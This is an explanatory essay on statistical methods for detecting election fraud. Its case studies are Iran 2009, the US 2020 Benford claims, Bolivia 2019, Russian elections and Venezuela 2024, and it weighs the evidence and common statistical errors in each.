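Even a well-calibrated last-digit test detects only some kinds of fraud. If someone stuffs a ballot box and officials then count its contents accurately, the last digit is still random. The test would also miss results that officials invented with a random number generator. Bochsler and colleagues note that vote counters with weak arithmetic may round figures to make their sums easier, without meaning to help any candidate. An excess of 0s and 5s would then show that the reported counts were inaccurate, but not that anyone had tried to change the result.

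### Iran's 2009 election

Iran held a presidential election on 12 June 2009, and officials declared a landslide victory for the incumbent, Mahmoud Ahmadinejad. Eight days later, Beber and Scacco (2009) argued in a Washington Post article, *The Devil Is in the Digits*, that someone had manipulated the results. They had examined 116 vote counts, one for each of four candidates in each of 29 provinces.

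The last digit was 7 in 17% of the Iranian counts and 5 in only 4%, compared with an expected 10% for each. They calculated that fewer than four in a hundred honest elections would have both a spike and a drop this large. They also checked the last two digits together, which in about 70% of honest counts should be different and not neighbours, such as 6 and 4. The Iranian figure was 62%, about nine pairs fewer than expected, and the probability of a shortfall this large in honest counts was under 4.2%.

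Beber and Scacco put the probability of both results occurring at less than 0.5%. A reader, Douglas Keenan, found an error in the calculation. *Iran's Numbers Even Fishier Than Previously Reported* (Bond, 2009) gives the corrected figure as 0.13%, the product of the two separate probabilities. Beber confirmed that multiplying them was correct.

However, the product of two p-values is not a p-value for the combined evidence. It leaves out elections that would look just as suspicious overall, such as one with p-values of 1% and 13%. For two independent tests whose p-values have the product k, the usual correction, called Fisher's method, is:

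combined p-value = k × (1 − ln k)

With k = 0.0013, this gives about 1%. None of these figures is the probability that the election was honest, although Bond's article presents the 0.13% that way.

The blog post *Do Statistics Reveal Election Fraud in Iran* (2009) raises a more basic objection. Beber and Scacco could have reported many other patterns, such as too many pairs of identical digits or of digits that differ by two. If they noticed the odd patterns first and calculated the probabilities afterwards, those probabilities are too low. If analysts could have reported any of ten independent patterns, each with a 4% chance of appearing in an honest election, the chance of finding at least two would be about 6%, compared with 0.16% for two patterns chosen in advance.

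The Numbers Guy's *Statistical Sleuthing on the Iran Election* reports Beber's reply that he and Scacco had taken their tests from earlier work on Nigerian elections. That answers much of the objection, because the idea to test last digits and neighbouring digits did not come from the Iranian data. It doesn't settle whether they had also decided beforehand to combine one unusually common digit with one unusually rare one. A published plan naming the exact tests would have settled that.

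Beber and Scacco further weakened their case when they reported, in a message that Gelman (2009) published on his blog, that the last digits of the county results did not look fraudulent. With about twelve counties per province, the county results were a much larger set of numbers, and they added up to the provincial totals. If the county counts were genuine, the provincial totals were too, and their odd digits were due to chance.

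Beber and Scacco suggested another explanation. Officials might have invented the provincial totals first and then altered the county figures to match. Changing one county in each province would make the last digits add up, and the test would not detect so few changes. This is possible, but they called it speculation and proposed it only after the county test had failed to find fraud. They remained "reasonably confident" that someone had tampered with the provincial figures, but acknowledged that Ahmadinejad might have won anyway.

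Mebane found no significant departure from Benford's law in the second digits of the counts from 366 towns once he allowed for testing four candidates. He also predicted each town's 2009 vote from its results in the first round of the 2005 election and the change in turnout since then. In more than half of the 320 towns he could match, the model fit Ahmadinejad's vote poorly, and Ahmadinejad's totals were more often above the prediction than below it. Mebane considered this moderately strong evidence of significant fraud. The model is more informative than the digits alone because it accounts for where each candidate's supporters lived, but a real change in political loyalties since 2005 could also make its predictions fail.

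### Benford charts of Biden's votes

On 7 November 2020, four days after the US presidential election, the website GNews made a much weaker claim than the one about Iran, in an article headed "Joe Biden's votes violate Benford's Law (Mathematics)". Truth or Fiction's *Does Benford's Law Prove Election Fraud in Biden Votes?* quotes the article's opening, which mentions the law's use on Iran's 2009 election as a reason to trust it. GNews applied the law to first digits in precinct results, the test Mebane had abandoned years earlier.

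Mebane rejected the claim. Physics World's *Benford's law and the 2020 US presidential election* summarises his explanation. The United States has two main parties and precincts of roughly equal size. If precincts have about 1,000 votes each and the candidates are close, most counts begin with 4, 5 or 6. In a working paper dated 10 November, Mebane applied second-digit tests and other statistical tools to precinct results from Fulton County in Georgia, Allegheny County in Pennsylvania, Milwaukee and Chicago, and found no signs of irregularity.

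A chart in which only one candidate departs from Benford's law would not be suspicious either. Suppose the loser's share in the example varied from 1% to 30% instead of staying at 30%. The loser's counts would range from 4 to 270 and could come much closer to the law, while the winner's counts would all lie between 280 and 891. The difference would come from how widely each candidate's counts were spread.

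Kossovsky and Miller, two specialists in Benford's law, also examined results from a number of states, counties and precincts. In *Report on Benford's Law Analysis of 2020 Presidential Election Data*, they found no sign of fraud with either the standard test or a new one that uses counts written in base 3. This contradicts the claim that digit tests revealed fraud, but passing such a test is weak evidence that a count is honest. In the simulations by Deckert and colleagues with varying district sizes, 60% of the fraudulent lists passed.

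Eggers, Garro and Grimmer (2021) reviewed the most prominent statistical claims of fraud in the 2020 election and found none of them convincing. They concluded that each supposed anomaly was either factually wrong or not unusual. An analyst can expose a factual error by checking the official figures. Checking whether a real pattern is unusual, such as the first digits of Biden's vote counts, requires comparing it with honest elections in similar precincts, where the same pattern would be normal.

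Johnson (2021), in *Constraining Localized Vote Tampering in the 2020 US Presidential Election*, tried to build a better null model than Benford's law. He predicted each county's vote from 672 demographic variables and its results in 2012 and 2016. The typical error was 1.5 percentage points, and he found no conclusive evidence of anomalies consistent with fraud. The error was about as large as the winning margins in the contested states, so the model could not confirm who had won them. But changing a state's result from a single county would require altering a much larger share of that county's votes, and the model detected tampering on that scale in some of Johnson's tests with artificial fraud.

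### Strategic voting and mobilisation

Researchers are still developing digit tests. *A novel Benford-based approach for detecting statistical anomalies in precinct-level election data* (2026) moves from testing first digits to testing the last two digits together. Mebane has also helped develop eforensics, software that Johnson describes as combining digit tests with models that treat the results as a mixture of honest and fraudulent voting. Such models can use turnout and each party's share of the vote, so analysts can use them to look for kinds of fraud that leave the last digits random.

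Ordinary politics also affects turnout and vote shares. In Scientific American's *What Does a Crooked Election Look Like?* (2018), Mebane warned that many irregular-looking patterns "can be produced by strategic behavior, or normal politics". He said the frontier of his own research was telling fraud apart from such behaviour.

Strategic voting means supporting a candidate or party other than one's favourite because the favourite is unlikely to win. In 2007, the Socialists risked falling below the 3% of the national vote needed to enter parliament. Deckert and colleagues explain that people in Donetsk who liked the Socialists' alliance with the Party of Regions therefore had good reason to vote for Regions or the Communists instead. If 100 Socialist supporters in a precinct vote for Regions, the reported counts are the same as if officials had moved 100 Socialist votes to Regions.

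Mobilisation can look like ballot stuffing in the same way. A precinct might have 1,000 registered voters, of whom 500 vote, 300 of them for the governing party. If the party persuades another 200 supporters to turn out, turnout rises from 50% to 70% and the party's share from 60% to 71%. If an official instead adds 200 false ballots for the party, the reported figures are the same. An investigator would have to check the number of ballots against the list of people who came to vote, and perhaps ask some of those people whether they had been there.

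## Bolivia 2019: the late swing towards Morales

Officials usually publish election results in stages, so analysts can study the order in which votes arrive as well as the counts. A candidate's share often changes during a count, and the losing side may take the change as a sign of fraud. This happened in Bolivia in October 2019, and the dispute contributed to President Evo Morales's resignation.

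Evo Morales had been president for thirteen years and was seeking another term, although voters had refused in 2016 to lift the term limit. He needed a lead of ten percentage points over the runner-up, Carlos Mesa, to avoid a runoff. On the evening of 20 October, with about 84% of the preliminary count complete, the electoral authority reported a lead of 7.87 points. It published no new results for almost a day, then announced a lead of 10.15 points. The final result, on 25 October, was a lead of 10.57 points.

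In a statement on 21 October (reprinted in MercoPress, 2019), observers from the Organization of American States (OAS) expressed concern at a "drastic and hard-to-explain change in the trend". The government agreed to an audit, and the OAS released its preliminary findings on 10 November. Morales accepted a new election that afternoon. Hours later, the heads of the military and the police asked him to resign, and he fled to Mexico.

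### The argument from the last 5%

Bolivian poll workers count the ballots at each voting booth and write the totals on a tally sheet. The OAS's *Electoral integrity analysis* (2019), which contains the preliminary findings, plots Morales's share on each sheet in order of time and draws a smoothed trend line through the points. The line stays near 46% for most of the night, turns upwards after 81% of the count and climbs more steeply at the end. In the last 5%, Morales won 60.5% of 290,402 votes and Mesa won 23.8%. Morales's share was more than 15 points higher than in the first 95%, and the OAS judged it statistically unlikely that he had really won by ten points.

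If the last 5% of votes had split like the rest, Morales's lead would have been about nine points. So the late votes did take him past the threshold, but this is suspicious only if late votes should resemble early ones, as the comparison assumed.

The OAS's final report, published in December, used a less demanding null model, in which Morales's share may drift during an honest count but sheets processed just before and just after any moment should be similar. The report claimed that his share jumped once officials had processed 95% of the vote. Idrobo, Kronick and Rodríguez (2022), in *Do shifts in late-counted votes signal fraud?*, point out that the OAS itself called the 95% mark arbitrary and did not say what kind of fraud would produce a jump there. The implied theory was that officials at the centre saw Morales falling short and added votes to all the sheets not yet processed.

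### How an honest count can swing

In an invented country, 600 urban and 400 rural booths each have the same number of voters. The incumbent loses every urban booth by 4 points and wins every rural booth by 34. Nobody cheats, but rural booths tend to report later.

| Part of the count | Urban sheets | Rural sheets | Incumbent's lead in this part | Lead so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First 50% | 400 | 100 | 3.6 | 3.6 |
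| Next 30% | 150 | 150 | 15.0 | 7.9 |
| Next 15% | 45 | 105 | 22.6 | 10.2 |
| Last 5% | 5 | 45 | 30.2 | 11.2 |

The lead grows from 3.6 to 11.2 points even though no booth's result depends on when it reports. An analyst who used the first 80% of results as a reference set would find the last 5% highly abnormal. EleutherAI's detectors had a similar problem when they were trained only on easy questions and then applied to hard ones.

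To avoid a runoff, Morales needed to lead by about 21 points on the 16% of sheets missing from the first announcement, assuming they held as many votes per sheet as the others. He led by about 25. Idrobo and colleagues found that his average lead rose from near zero among the earliest booths to report to about 40 points among those that reported at the end of the evening, so a 25-point lead among the late sheets fits the wider trend.

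They suggest that education explains much of this trend. Officials choose each booth's poll workers at random from its own voters. Where people have less schooling, voting and counting probably take a little longer, and support for Morales is higher. Small delays matter because almost all the sheets arrived within four and a half hours. At the busiest time, a ten-minute delay moved a booth from the 36th to the 46th percentile.

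To test how much of the swing depended on which places reported late, Idrobo and colleagues measured how fast Morales's lead grew with reporting time. Without adjustment, it grew by 7.4 points every 45 minutes. Adjusting for whether a booth was in the eastern and southern lowlands, where Morales is less popular, reduced this to 4.3 points. Adjusting for education and rurality reduced it to 3.7, for each polling place's vote in the 2016 referendum to 1.9, and for differences between Bolivia's nine departments, or regions, to 0.8.

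These figures are good evidence that the places that reported late mostly supported Morales already. They are weaker evidence about education, because adjusting for education and rurality together removed only 0.6 points, and education was measured for whole municipalities. The small remainder also does not prove that the count was honest. If officials had added votes in proportion to Morales's earlier support, the adjustment for the 2016 vote would have hidden much of the fraud.

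Large late swings happen elsewhere without a dispute of this kind. In Brazil's 2018 presidential election, Fernando Haddad won 27% of the first 93% of votes counted and more than 43% of the rest. The order in which officials counted mail ballots caused similar confusion in the United States in 2020.

### A real jump and an artificial one

Reporting order explains a gradual rise, but the OAS had also seen a sudden one. Before a sheet entered the preliminary count, operators in a central office checked a photograph of it against the totals sent from the polling place. They received the waiting photographs in random order. Checking stopped at about 8:07 p.m. and resumed the next morning, but booths kept sending sheets in the meantime. The first sheets checked in the morning were therefore a mix of all the sheets that had come in late.

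Idrobo and colleagues illustrate the effect with 100 sheets on which the incumbent's share starts at 10% and rises by half a point per sheet. If officials check the first 50 in order and shuffle the rest, the share goes from 34.5% on the fiftieth sheet to an expected 47.3% on the next. (The paper gives 25% and 42.5%, which do not follow from its own assumptions, but there is a jump either way.)

The overnight pause came when operators had checked 95.6% of the votes they would eventually check. The preliminary findings correctly showed a jump there but treated it as suspicious. The final report used the 95.0% mark instead, about three minutes earlier, and the jump it showed there came from the method used to draw the trend line.

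The OAS had drawn separate lines before and after the cutoff, using a method that replaces each point with a weighted average of its neighbours. At the cutoff, all the neighbours are on one side. Suppose Morales's share rises steadily by one point for every 1% of the count, and each average covers sheets up to 4% away. Just before the cutoff, the average includes only earlier sheets and is two points too low. Just after it, the average includes only later sheets and is two points too high. With equal weights, the graph then shows a jump where there is none:

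apparent jump = slope × width of the window = 1 × 4 = 4 points

A better method fits a short sloping line on each side of the cutoff and reads off its value there. When Idrobo and colleagues made only this change, the jump disappeared. A formal test estimated it at 2.7 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −4.4 to 7.3. The data are compatible with no jump, but the test was not very sensitive. Moving 5.7% of the last 5% of votes from Mesa to Morales would account for the 0.57 points by which Morales cleared the threshold, and the interval includes a 5.7-point jump. The reanalysis removed the OAS's evidence for a jump but did not rule out that someone had added votes.

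The graph also left out 1,513 sheets (4.4% of the total) that operators never checked in the preliminary system. The final report said that its analysis included them as late reporters. If they were late, they made up 82% of the votes in the last 5%, and adding them at the end removes both the jump and the upturn. Irfan Nooruddin, who carried out the analysis for the OAS, replied that the report had never claimed to include them in that graph. Some of the sheets may not have been late, since operators left out sheets for reasons such as illegible writing. But the claim about the last 5% depends on how these sheets are treated, so the report should have explained why the graph left them out.

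The third error was in the code. As a further check, the OAS used time stamps from the slower official count, in which Morales's share also seemed to rise sharply at the end. The program had sorted the times alphabetically, so 7:01 p.m. came directly after 7:01 a.m. David Rosnick of the Center for Economic and Policy Research (CEPR), a Washington think tank critical of the OAS, noticed the mistake. Sorting the times correctly removed the sharp rise.

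In Good Authority's *Yes, Bolivia's 2019 election was problematic. Here's why*, Nooruddin defends the break at 95% and compares sheets before and after it within six departments. This comparison rules out an explanation based only on which departments finished last. But each department contains both towns and villages, so the late sheets could still come from different kinds of places than the early ones.

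An earlier OAS analysis, of Honduras's 2017 election, had relied on a similar comparison. Its graphs showed the opposition's lead collapsing in all eighteen departments. Idrobo and colleagues found that the curves were identical in shape and scale, apparently because somebody had plotted the national trend against each department's time stamps. The graphs therefore probably didn't provide separate evidence from each department.

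### Other statistical evidence of fraud

In a 2019 paper, the economists Diego Escobari and Gary Hoover looked for fraud by comparing booths in the same polling place that reported before and after the authority stopped publishing results. This is a better design than comparing whole regions, because neighbouring booths should have similar voters. Morales did slightly better in the later booths, which they called statistically significant evidence of fraud.

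Booths in the same polling place differ, though, because Bolivian officials assign voters to them by surname, and surnames are related to ethnicity. About a third of people whose surnames begin with C have indigenous names, compared with 1.4% of those under R or S. Idrobo and colleagues also found that Morales did better in later booths at the same polling place even before publication stopped. In their version of the comparison, he did 0.6 points better in the later booths, but the difference fell to zero once they allowed for this steady trend.

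Idrobo and colleagues could not establish what caused the trend itself. Invalid ballots also became more common in later booths, as one would expect if less educated voters made more mistakes. But poll workers who supported Morales could have produced the same pattern by spoiling opposition ballots, which would also have taken time. They acknowledge this possibility and leave it to future work.

In a longer analysis published in 2024, Escobari and Hoover found that Morales's lead grew faster with reporting time than support for him had in the 2016 referendum, even after adjusting for surnames and location. They attributed 2.88% of the total vote to fraud, which would easily have been decisive. They reasoned that tampered sheets arrive late because fraud takes time. Idrobo, Kronick and Rodríguez replied in *On Unfounded Claims of Electoral Fraud in Bolivia* (2024) that a wider political gap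 between town and country would also make the trend steeper. This is plausible, but they do not measure how much the gap had changed.

Their answer to another of the 2024 findings is much stronger. Escobari and Hoover reported that Morales's lead jumped by 10.87 points after 95% of booths had sent in their sheets. Votes from 2016, the election Escobari and Hoover had used as their clean comparison, show a jump at the same point, so the places on either side of the cutoff must already have differed politically. Rosnick (2022) likewise concludes that Escobari and Hoover's methods detect fraud where none exists.

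Some statistical searches for fraud cast doubt on the result, but Mebane (2019) used his eforensics model to estimate 22,519 "fraudulent" votes for Morales, which he considered too few to have decided the election. Ordinary politics can also produce patterns that look irregular, as Mebane has warned elsewhere.

Models that compare booths within a polling place can miss fraud as well. CEPR added false votes to the Bolivian data to test what such models would catch. The models detected votes added to late booths but missed a larger number spread evenly across all the booths in the affected polling places.

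### Servers and tally sheets

The OAS always based its case on more than the trend. Its preliminary findings also covered technology, the custody of election material and the tally sheets. According to the auditors, after the count was interrupted, officials redirected data from 350 computers to a server that was missing from the official plans and outside the monitoring company's control. Nobody mentioned this server until the auditors found it. The software supplier also had direct access to the official database and could change data without using the normal application.

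Handwriting experts examined 333 questionable sheets, chosen from booths where Morales's party had won 99% of the vote and from neighbouring booths. They found irregularities in 78, or 23%. In some polling places, one person had completed every sheet, and sometimes that person was the party's representative. The auditors also found forged signatures, and sheets from booths abroad with more votes than recorded voters.

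In its final report, the OAS alleged "malicious manipulation" (DW, *'Overwhelming' evidence of Bolivia vote rigging*, 2019). Morales rejected the findings as politically motivated. According to CEPR, the OAS complained that its critics had neglected the hidden servers and the flawed sheets. The complaint is fair against the work on time trends, because correcting a trend line cannot explain a forged signature. Idrobo and colleagues say they have not shown that the election was free of fraud.

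But the physical evidence does not show how many votes anyone changed. The 23% applies to sheets selected because they looked suspicious, so it is a poor guide to the other 34,000. At around 170 votes per sheet, the 78 irregular ones held about 13,000 votes. If all of these had been for Morales and officials had thrown them out, his lead would still have been about 10.4 points. However, the auditors expected to find more irregular sheets with more time, and protesters had burned some of the originals. CEPR's *Observing the Observers* accepts that the election had management problems but argues that the OAS did not show that any of them altered the outcome.

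An undisclosed server is a serious security failure because it gives someone an opportunity to alter results. Auditors could investigate whether anyone did so by comparing the published totals with the paper sheets. CEPR's *Preliminary Analysis of the Findings of the Final Report* argues that the OAS could have done more of this checking. Prosecutors later concluded, with help from international experts, that technical errors had caused the overnight pause. By then Morales's party was back in power, which gave his opponents a reason to distrust the finding.

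### An alarm before anyone could check it

The OAS issued its first warning within a day of the election. On 22 October, CEPR called for a retraction, arguing that results from later booths often differ from those of earlier ones. Outsiders could make that general objection immediately, but they could not find the sorting error until the OAS released its data and code in 2020, in response to an early draft by Idrobo and colleagues. Morales had left the country months earlier.

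Meanwhile, the statistical claim had become part of the case against Morales. A committee in the city of Santa Cruz drafted a resignation letter for him to sign, and the first reason it listed was the "inexplicable change in the vote trend". His decision to run again had already divided the country, and the preliminary findings of 10 November added problems with the servers and forged signatures, so nobody can say whether he would have stayed in office without the statistical claim.

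Within a week of the change of government, security forces killed twenty of Morales's supporters in two incidents. The interim government charged dozens of his former officials and allies, and twice postponed the new election, which it had first planned for early 2020. Bolivians voted again in October 2020 and gave 55.1% of the vote to Luis Arce, Morales's former economy minister, who won without a runoff.

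Election observers have reason to speak quickly, because a warning may be useless once a fraudulent winner has taken office. But the OAS could have reported the unexplained halt on 21 October and demanded access to the tally sheets without calling the vote trend hard to explain. Idrobo and colleagues recommend publishing data and code with any statistical finding. In a disputed election, many researchers would start checking at once, and they might have found a mistake as simple as the alphabetical sorting within days.

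Academic critics and defenders of the result need the same scrutiny. One of the three researchers behind the 2022 paper, Francisco Rodríguez, is also affiliated with CEPR, so it matters that the journal had its own analyst reproduce the results. Escobari and Hoover shared their source data but declined to provide their code or final dataset. To repeat the analysis, Idrobo and colleagues would have had to match more than 5,000 polling places between two elections and guess how the pair had handled those that had opened, closed or changed size. They could reproduce the jump only approximately.

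The dispute has outlasted the government that replaced Morales. Erbol's *Vocal del TSE emprende gestiones para recuperar daño económico* (2026) reports that in July 2026 a member of Bolivia's electoral tribunal began trying to recover more than 233 million bolivianos spent on the annulled election.

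## Russia and Venezuela: election alarms tested against other evidence

Bolivia's late swing had a plausible innocent explanation, because the places that favoured Morales also tended to report late. A pattern is much stronger evidence of fraud if honest voting almost never produces it. Russia provides a good example. Its polling stations report ballot counts on official forms that contain no percentages. Kobak, Shpilkin and Pshenichnikov (2014), in *Integer Percentages as Electoral Falsification Fingerprints*, found that in repeated elections, more of these counts than expected produced a whole-number percentage, such as a turnout of exactly 75%.

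They examined the seven federal elections from 2000 to 2012, each with about 95,000 polling stations. They calculated each station's percentage turnout and the leading candidate or party's percentage of the vote, and counted a percentage as whole if it was within 0.05 percentage points of an integer. A station with 974 registered voters cannot have a turnout of exactly 70%, but 682 voters make 70.02%, which counts as whole.

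If every percentage were equally likely, one figure in ten would be whole, and the probability that at least one of a station's two figures was whole would be 1 − 0.9² = 19%. This calculation is unreliable for small stations. At a station with 100 registered voters, for example, every possible turnout is a whole percentage. Kobak and colleagues therefore left out stations with fewer than 100 voters and simulated the rest.

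The simulation treated each polling station's reported turnout and vote share as its voters' true inclinations and randomly generated a new result from them. If a station with 1,000 registered voters reported a turnout of 70%, each simulated voter had a 70% chance of turning out, and the simulated turnout typically missed 70% by a point or more. Each station kept its size and political leaning, but chance moved its results above or below any round number it had reported. Repeating the simulation 10,000 times showed how many stations to expect with whole-number percentages if there had been no manipulation.

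The actual counts of whole-number stations in 2000 and 2003 were well within the simulated range. From 2004 on, every election had more of these stations than any of the 10,000 simulations. The excess was around 1,000 stations, except in 2008, when it was almost 2,000. Ten thousand simulations cannot support a p-value much below 0.0001, but a rough calculation suggests the true p-value is far smaller. With 90,000 stations, chance would produce about 17,000 whole-number stations, with a standard deviation of about 120, so an excess of 1,000 is more than eight standard deviations.

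### Why honest voting hardly explains it

Innocent rounding of the vote counts cannot explain much of the excess, because a round count rarely gives a round percentage. When Kobak and colleagues removed the stations whose counts ended in zero, the excess shrank only slightly. They found no excess at half percentages such as 74.5%, and none of any kind in Spain in 2011, Germany in 2009 or Poland in 2010. Families who vote together would not produce the excess either, because group voting makes results vary more, which blurs any peak.

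The pattern of the peaks suggests that officials were aiming at targets. The peaks appear only above about 70%, though clerks who were merely careless with percentages should also have left peaks near 50%. They are highest at multiples of five. They rise sharply at the whole number and tail off above it, as they would if officials wanted to reach 80%, for example, and did not mind slightly overshooting. Most of the excess came from 15 regions, including Moscow, that together had about 30% of the country's voters.

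Kobak and colleagues call their indicator "irrefutable", which is fair if it means that chance did not produce the excess. They accept that it cannot measure how many votes were false, and it is also a poor guide to individual stations. If 1,000 of some 18,000 stations with whole-number percentages are surplus, only about one in eighteen owes its round figure to whatever caused the excess. An investigator who accused every station with a turnout of exactly 75% could be wrong most of the time, even though the nationwide evidence is very strong.

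### Turnout and the winner's share

Ballot stuffing leaves no peak at whole-number percentages unless the stuffers aim for a particular percentage, but it raises both turnout and the favoured candidate's share. In *It's not the voting that's democracy, it's the counting*, Klimek, Yegorov and colleagues (2012) plotted turnout against the winner's share for each local unit in elections in eleven countries. The units form a single cluster in most countries, but in Russia and Uganda the cluster stretches towards 100% on both measures, with a second peak near that point.

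Their model starts with an honest election, in which each unit draws its turnout and vote share from normal distributions fitted to the main cluster. It then adds two kinds of fraud:

- incremental fraud, in which a unit moves some ballots from non-voters and the opposition to the winner
- extreme fraud, in which a unit moves almost all of them.

The program tries every combination of the two rates, in steps of one percentage point, and keeps the one that best reproduces the real vote distribution. For Russia in 2011, the best fit had incremental fraud in 64% of units and extreme fraud in 3.3%. The rates were 39% and 2.1% for Russia in 2012, and 49% and 1.1% for Uganda. For the other countries, they were zero or close to it.

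These are shares of units, not of votes, and they depend on the model of an honest election. If turnout in a country's towns is 50% and the governing party wins 45% there, while turnout in its villages is 80% and the party wins 75%, the plot will stretch towards the top right even with no false ballots. Klimek and colleagues found milder effects like this in their own data. Canada has two clusters because Quebec votes differently from the English-speaking provinces, and Finland's cluster spreads in two directions, apparently because a controversial party mobilised voters on both sides.

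They concede that such differences could change the estimate of incremental fraud, but say that they cannot explain the extreme fraud. That claim is too strong, since a barracks or a closed hospital might honestly report figures near 100%. But in 2011 United Russia received every vote in about 3,000 Russian units with more than two million registered voters, and such places are unlikely to account for all of them.

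The whole-number test helps here because differences between town and country cannot create peaks at 80% and 85%. When Kobak and colleagues removed their 15 suspect regions, the cluster near 100% vanished and the link between turnout and vote share became much weaker. Part of this agreement comes from how they chose the regions, because selecting by the height of the peaks between 70% and 99% favours regions where many stations report high figures. Still, the overlap makes it much harder to explain the turnout pattern by innocent causes alone.

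### Duplicate ballot bags in Vlasikha

Both methods infer fraud from results alone. In September 2024, the town council election in Vlasikha, near Moscow, gave researchers a rare chance to compare statistical signs of fraud with physical ones at every polling station. Voting lasted three days. After each of the first two, officials sealed the ballots in a numbered security bag and locked it in a safe. In *Dual approach to proving electoral fraud via statistics and forensics*, Podlazov and Makarov (2025) compared photographs and videos of the bags taken before and after overnight storage. At seven of the nine stations, the sealing tape had changed in width, position or lettering, although its number was the same. At one of them, somebody had replaced a bag with a factory-made duplicate and forged the signatures. The 11 bags with visible signs of tampering held 1,479 ballots, more than two-fifths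 of all paper ballots.

The statistical evidence came from the count, when officials read each ballot aloud. Genuine ballots should come out in fairly random order, while a batch of false ones may produce a long run of identical votes. If half the voters choose a candidate, the chance that the next 30 ballots all name that candidate is about one in a billion. A run could start at any of about 350 ballots and be any of 22 kinds (votes or missing votes for each of 11 candidates), so the chance of finding one somewhere is at most about seven in a million. Podlazov and Makarov made a similar correction for the 22 kinds. They also tested whether the votes switched less often than expected, which can expose a false batch that officials have partly mixed with other ballots.

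| Polling station | Signs of tampering with the bags | Smaller p-value of the two tests |
|---|---|---|
| 215 | None | 0.006 |
| 217 | Both bags | 0.003 |
| 212 | Both bags | 0.00005 |
| 213 | Second bag | 0.00003 |
| 218 | Both bags | 10⁻¹¹ |
| 214 | Second bag | 10⁻¹⁸ |
| 219 | First bag | 10⁻²⁰ |
| 216 | Both bags | 10⁻²¹ |
| 220 | Inconclusive | 10⁻³⁰ |

Podlazov and Makarov report that the two kinds of evidence agree at eight stations, seven fraudulent and one honest. At the ninth, station 220, the photographs were inconclusive, but the officials read out three packs of ballots all marked for the same five candidates. The packs held 129 ballots, the same number as the first day's bag.

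The agreement is impressive but less clear-cut than "eight out of nine" suggests. The two tests barely separate station 217, where someone had tampered with both bags, from the honest station 215. Podlazov and Makarov classify 217 as fraudulent using a further test, which looks at ballots marked for all five leading candidates and gives a p-value of about 10⁻¹⁴. The honest station's p-value of 0.006 would itself raise an alarm at the 1% level, perhaps because ballots are not entirely independent. One honest station is also far too few to measure a false-positive rate.

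Makarov also sat on the town's election commission and reported the fraud to the police, so a repeat of the photo comparison by someone who has not seen the count transcripts would be useful. Nobody can re-examine all the bags, because the police destroyed some they had seized. The study supports statistical tests of the order of votes. It did not check the whole-number test, for which nine stations would have provided little data.

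### Three totals that were too round

The alarm over Venezuela's presidential election of 28 July 2024 was far simpler. Shortly after midnight, with 80% of the tally sheets counted, the National Electoral Council (CNE) declared that President Nicolás Maduro had beaten Edmundo González by 51.2% to 44.2%. It announced a total of 10,058,774 votes, and multiplying this total by the rounded percentages gives the announced counts to the nearest vote.

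| | Percentage | Percentage × total | Announced votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maduro | 51.2% | 5,150,092.29 | 5,150,092 |
| González | 44.2% | 4,445,978.11 | 4,445,978 |
| Others | 4.6% | 462,703.60 | 462,704 |

CounterPunch's *CNN's Fraudulent Analysis of Fraud in the Venezuelan Presidential Election* (2024) objected that the CNE had divided the votes by the total and rounded to one decimal place, as is normal. That would explain the percentages but not the counts. About 10,000 different counts for Maduro, such as 5,153,000, would have rounded to 51.2%, and the CNE announced the one obtained by multiplying the total vote by 51.2%.

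In an honest count, the chance of this match is therefore about 1 in 10,000 each for Maduro and González. The remaining votes then match almost automatically, so the combined chance is about 1 in 100 million, the figure the statistician Andrew Gelman gave CNN.

People noticed the Venezuelan pattern only after seeing the numbers, so here too the calculation must account for other patterns they would have found equally odd. In Iran's presidential election a month earlier, five published totals were all multiples of three. The chance of that is 1 in 243, but hundreds of other patterns would have looked just as odd. The Venezuelan pattern is far rarer. Even if any of 1,000 patterns this rare would have struck observers equally, the chance of seeing one would be only about 1 in 100,000.

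Gelman (2014) had already pointed to the same feature in Syria's official results, which gave Bashar al-Assad 10,319,723 votes, or 88.7%. The announcement called this a share of the valid votes, but his total matches 88.7% of all ballots, valid and invalid, to the nearest vote. His share of the valid votes would have been 92.2%.

### What the coincidence can and cannot prove

The newspaper Diario de Los Andes' *Terence Tao, ganador del Nobel de Matemáticas* reports an interview in which the mathematician Terence Tao also gave the figure of 1 in 100 million. Its headline turned this into the probability that the results were authentic. That is the usual misreading of a p-value. Tao had explained the difference in an August 2024 blog post, *What are the odds, II*, which uses Bayes' theorem to compare two explanations:

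new odds of fraud = earlier odds of fraud × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if there was fraud, divided by its probability if there was none. A result that would be very unlikely in an honest election is little evidence of fraud if it would be just as unlikely in a fraudulent one.

Tao's earlier analysis of a Philippine lottery, which Scientific American's *How math can reveal lottery fraud* describes, shows why. In October 2022 the six winning numbers were all multiples of nine. Any set of six numbers has a chance of about 1 in 29 million in a fair draw, so that figure alone is not suspicious. The result is evidence of rigging only if a rigged draw is more likely than a fair one to produce these numbers, which means a likelihood ratio above 1. But someone rigging a lottery has good reason to avoid a result that everyone will notice.

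Fraud could have produced the Venezuelan pattern in a simple way. Tao suggested in the interview that the president could have told the council which percentages he wanted, and officials would then only have needed to multiply them by the total vote. He called manipulation a plausible explanation and chance an implausible one.

However, the round shares support only this kind of fraud. Officials who added a million false votes to a real count would be no more likely than honest ones to get round shares. The pattern could also have an innocent cause. An employee preparing the announcement may have had the true total and correctly rounded percentages, but not the candidates' votes, and calculated those by multiplying. Each candidate's count would then be wrong by up to about 5,000 votes, but the announced winner would be correct.

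To see how the pattern changes the probability of these explanations, suppose an observer gives each of the two unusual ones a 1% probability before seeing the totals.

| Explanation | Probability before | Chance of the pattern | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officials announced the votes as counted | 98% | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 2 million |
| An employee rebuilt the totals from honest percentages | 1% | Nearly certain | 50% |
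| Officials built the totals from dictated percentages | 1% | Nearly certain | 50% |

The pattern nearly rules out the ordinary explanation. It does not help to choose between the other two, because it is equally likely under both.

Other features of the announcement did not settle the matter either, since they could have come from fabrication or from a hasty summary. The analyst Magdaleno, quoted by ABC 17 News, noted that it left out invalid votes, lumped eight candidates together and called the result irreversible. Maduro led by about 704,000 votes with at least 2.3 million still to count, so González could have caught up by winning the remaining votes by some 30 points.

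On 2 August the CNE published a second bulletin with separate totals for all ten candidates. Maduro's share was now 51.95%, and his votes no longer matched a rounded percentage. Some people noticed that the invalid votes came to exactly 0.41%, but this is weak evidence. Any one total has about a 1 in 1,240 chance of matching a percentage to a hundredth of a point, so the chance that at least one of the eleven published totals would match is about 1%. The less round figures would fit either an employee correcting a mistake or officials who had read the criticism.

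### The tally sheets

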